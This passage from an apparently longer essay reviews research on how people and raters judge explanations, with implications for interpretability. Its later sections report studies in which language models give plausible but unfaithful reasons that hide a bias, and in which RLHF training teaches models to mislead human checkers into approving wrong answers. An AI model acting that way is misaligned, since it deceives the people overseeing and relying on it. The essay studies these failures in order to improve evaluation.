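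Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, thinks scientists may not be very different from laypeople. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) also argues that researchers should take this possibility seriously. Keil attributes the success of science partly to scientists learning to draw on what others understand, so that no individual needs the whole explanation. Both works extend findings about laypeople to scientists. If they are right to do so, researchers who feel that they understand a network should write the mechanism out in full, as a member of Olah's team did by building a copy of the curve circuit by hand.

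Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one just repeated that people make mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants read versions that also included irrelevant references to brain scans and the frontal lobes.

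*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original study, which tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. The brain information made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Experts liked the good explanations less when they contained brain information.

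Väth and colleagues also report ratings that 887 biology and biochemistry students gave in lectures between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one version of the example above on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Explanation | Without brain information | With irrelevant brain information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The irrelevant sentence mainly made the good explanation less satisfying and hardly helped the bad one, which reduced the difference between them from 0.87 to 0.21. The results varied a lot from year to year and concern a single example.

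The team then ran a preregistered online experiment with 430 people and 18 examples. People at every level of expertise preferred the good explanations, but by a surprisingly small margin. Brain information raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. An earlier analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants likewise found a mild effect in laypeople.

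According to *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, several studies failed to confirm that pictures of brains make a claim more convincing. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) found that people trusted an article about a brain study when its conclusion matched what they already believed. Readers might react to an explanation that mentions attention heads and circuits as people did to one that mentions the frontal lobes, but these experiments did not test that.

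### What research teams choose, and what they say they value

Scientists have methods that laypeople lack, but they still have to choose among them. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans, taken while 108 people decided whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses and answered yes or no to each. One hypothesis was that activity in a certain region increases with the size of a possible gain.

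No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of the teams reported an effect, and for three others about 6 per cent did. For the remaining five, the share was between 21 and 37 per cent. On average across the nine hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. Yet before the teams applied their cut-offs, many of their maps of brain activity were similar, even between teams that later gave opposite answers.

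The study shows that competent researchers can make defensible choices and still draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Nobody knew the true answers, so it doesn't show which teams were right. It also doesn't show that any team chose its method because it liked the result. The hypotheses were about where activity occurs, not which of several mechanisms produces it. A closer test for mechanistic interpretability would give many teams the same network and ask each to explain one behaviour. The three accounts of networks that multiply permutations are a small, unplanned version of such a test.

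For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19, and recorded which values researchers appealed to when justifying their work. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation to new cases in 89 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. Only 15 per cent linked the project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm.

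These figures describe what influential authors tell their readers. They may not reveal the authors' motives, because people who want to publish give the reasons they expect reviewers to accept. The papers are also about machine learning in general. They offer some evidence that the field rewards measurable performance, and this could affect the explanations researchers pursue. They can't show that anyone accepted a false explanation for that reason.

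### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Most had seen attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then showed practitioners pairs of conflicting attributions and asked which they would rely on. Many used rules of thumb, such as trusting a familiar method or the result that matched their intuition, and some had no way to decide.

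Methods that conflict in this way can both be correct. The XOR network outputs 0 for the input 1, 1. Changing either bit alone raises the output to 1, so a method that changes one bit at a time scores both bits as important. Another common method starts from 0, 0 and changes the bits to 1 in turn, crediting each bit with the change in output it causes, averaged over the two possible orders. Whichever bit comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0, so each bit gets an average score of (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The first result concerns small changes to this input, and the second concerns the difference between this input and 0, 0. A practitioner who picks the more intuitive result may pick one that doesn't address their question.

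Some users still do not know how to check the quality of an explanation, according to a survey in Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. The survey received 43 responses, and its main results are based on the 34 people who had used methods for explaining an already trained model, about 71 per cent of whom worked in academia. When asked "What challenges did you encounter with the implementation of XAI [explainable AI] methods?", 15 of the 34 (44.1 per cent) ticked "I did not know how to check the explanation quality". Respondents could tick several answers.

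| What the 34 respondents reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Checked explanations against expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Checked them with a clear quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct because they matched expectations | 14.7% |
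| Did not check, and were unsure whether they were correct | 8.8% |

The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 34 people would only place the true share between about 30 and 60 per cent. Only four respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey provides little evidence about that field. But it does show that some experienced users accept explanations because they match what the users already expected. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge has a similar weakness, because it can make a correct explanation of a faulty model look wrong. If a network classifies lesions by the ruler in the photograph, a dermatologist will find a heat map over the ruler less sensible than one over the lesion.

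Despite these difficulties, about three-quarters of the respondents thought the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. They also cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused.

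Researchers seldom check whether explanations help anyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify the claims in 617 papers on explanation from three major machine-learning conferences. They found that 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11 per cent included a study with users. These figures are approximate, because they checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

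### When explanations help people and when they harm them

Even a correct explanation can make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) had a program learn rules for winning noughts and crosses. They disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources so that players could not rely on experience. During training, some players saw the correct moves, and others also saw explanations based on the program's rules. The main analysis compared 29 people from each group, all of whom had middling scores at the start.

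The explanations helped players in positions they could win in two moves, made no clear difference when one move was enough, and lowered scores when winning took three. Ai and colleagues think the rule for three moves was too long to learn, so players remembered only parts of it. The rule for one move was short but saved no effort over looking at the board. On this account, an explanation helps only if people can learn it and if using it is easier than solving the problem unaided. The evidence is limited, since three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect.

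A common danger with chatbots is that their explanations persuade people too easily. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). People relied more on the chatbot's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

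When an explanation makes people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, its overall benefit depends on how often the system is right. Suppose it raises the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, people will accept 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones in every hundred. If it is right 30 per cent of the time, they will accept 3 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones. A study of an accurate system could therefore report that explanations improve decisions even though they don't help people recognise mistakes.

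Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Explanations that expressed the model's uncertainty brought people's confidence closer to the model's accuracy.

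### Plausible and faithful explanations

These results fit a distinction between an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility, meaning how convincing it seems to a person. Someone who reads an explanation without examining the system can directly judge only its plausibility.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a plausible explanation can be very unfaithful to how a model reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and the reasons they wrote almost never mentioned the pattern. A reader who saw only the question and the reasons might well have found them convincing. Turpin's team discovered that the reasons were unfaithful by reordering the options in the examples and seeing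 the answers change.

An explanation can also be faithful without being convincing. The complete record of a network's operations is perfectly faithful, but nobody would find it convincing because nobody could follow it. A learned system may also work in ways that people find strange, so raters who reward familiar reasoning may reject an accurate account of it.

Human preferences still have a reasonable defence. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that the qualities people value in explanations are parts of Bayes' rule. If so, someone who gives each quality the right weight will reach nearly the same verdict as someone who calculates the explanation's probability, which few people can do. Some of the experiments support this view. The students in Lombrozo's experiment relied on simplicity most when they had no other information, and people generally rated good explanations of psychological findings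 higher than bad ones.

The defence depends on how much weight people give each value. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists overvalue links between facts compared with simplicity. A secret plot connects many events but requires many hidden assumptions. In the earlier example of two units that always agree, someone who ignored the penalty for complexity would accept the shared cause after the first agreeing pair instead of the sixth.

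A shortcut that works for ordinary explanations can also fail when someone designs explanations to exploit it. Explanation hacking, described earlier, is deliberate, but training can cause the same failure without anyone intending to deceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models trained to earn human approval. The training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. People who had only a few minutes to check each answer approved incorrect answers more often after the training, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. Models that learn to write explanations for high ratings could mislead people in the same way.

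Using a language model as the rater doesn't remove this problem, since such models learn from human writing and often from human ratings. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers by adding reworded versions of points already in them. Two of the three models tested each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, while the strongest, GPT-4, did so in 2. Newer, stronger models may resist this trick but still share other human preferences. People and a model may therefore agree that an explanation is good because they like the same things about it.

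The meaning of a rating depends on the raters' task. Scoring an explanation for clarity measures its plausibility, while using it to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs tests it against the network. Heap and colleagues tested descriptions of features by prediction, but descriptions for random networks often scored about as well as those for trained networks, so even accurate predictions may not show anything about what training produced.

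Before relying on ratings, researchers can test the raters, much as Weisberg and colleagues did when they added the same brain information to good and bad explanations. They could take a network whose mechanism they know, write a true and a false explanation of it in the same style and at the same length, and have the raters score both. If the scores are about equal, high scores from these raters for explanations of other networks are no evidence that those explanations are faithful.
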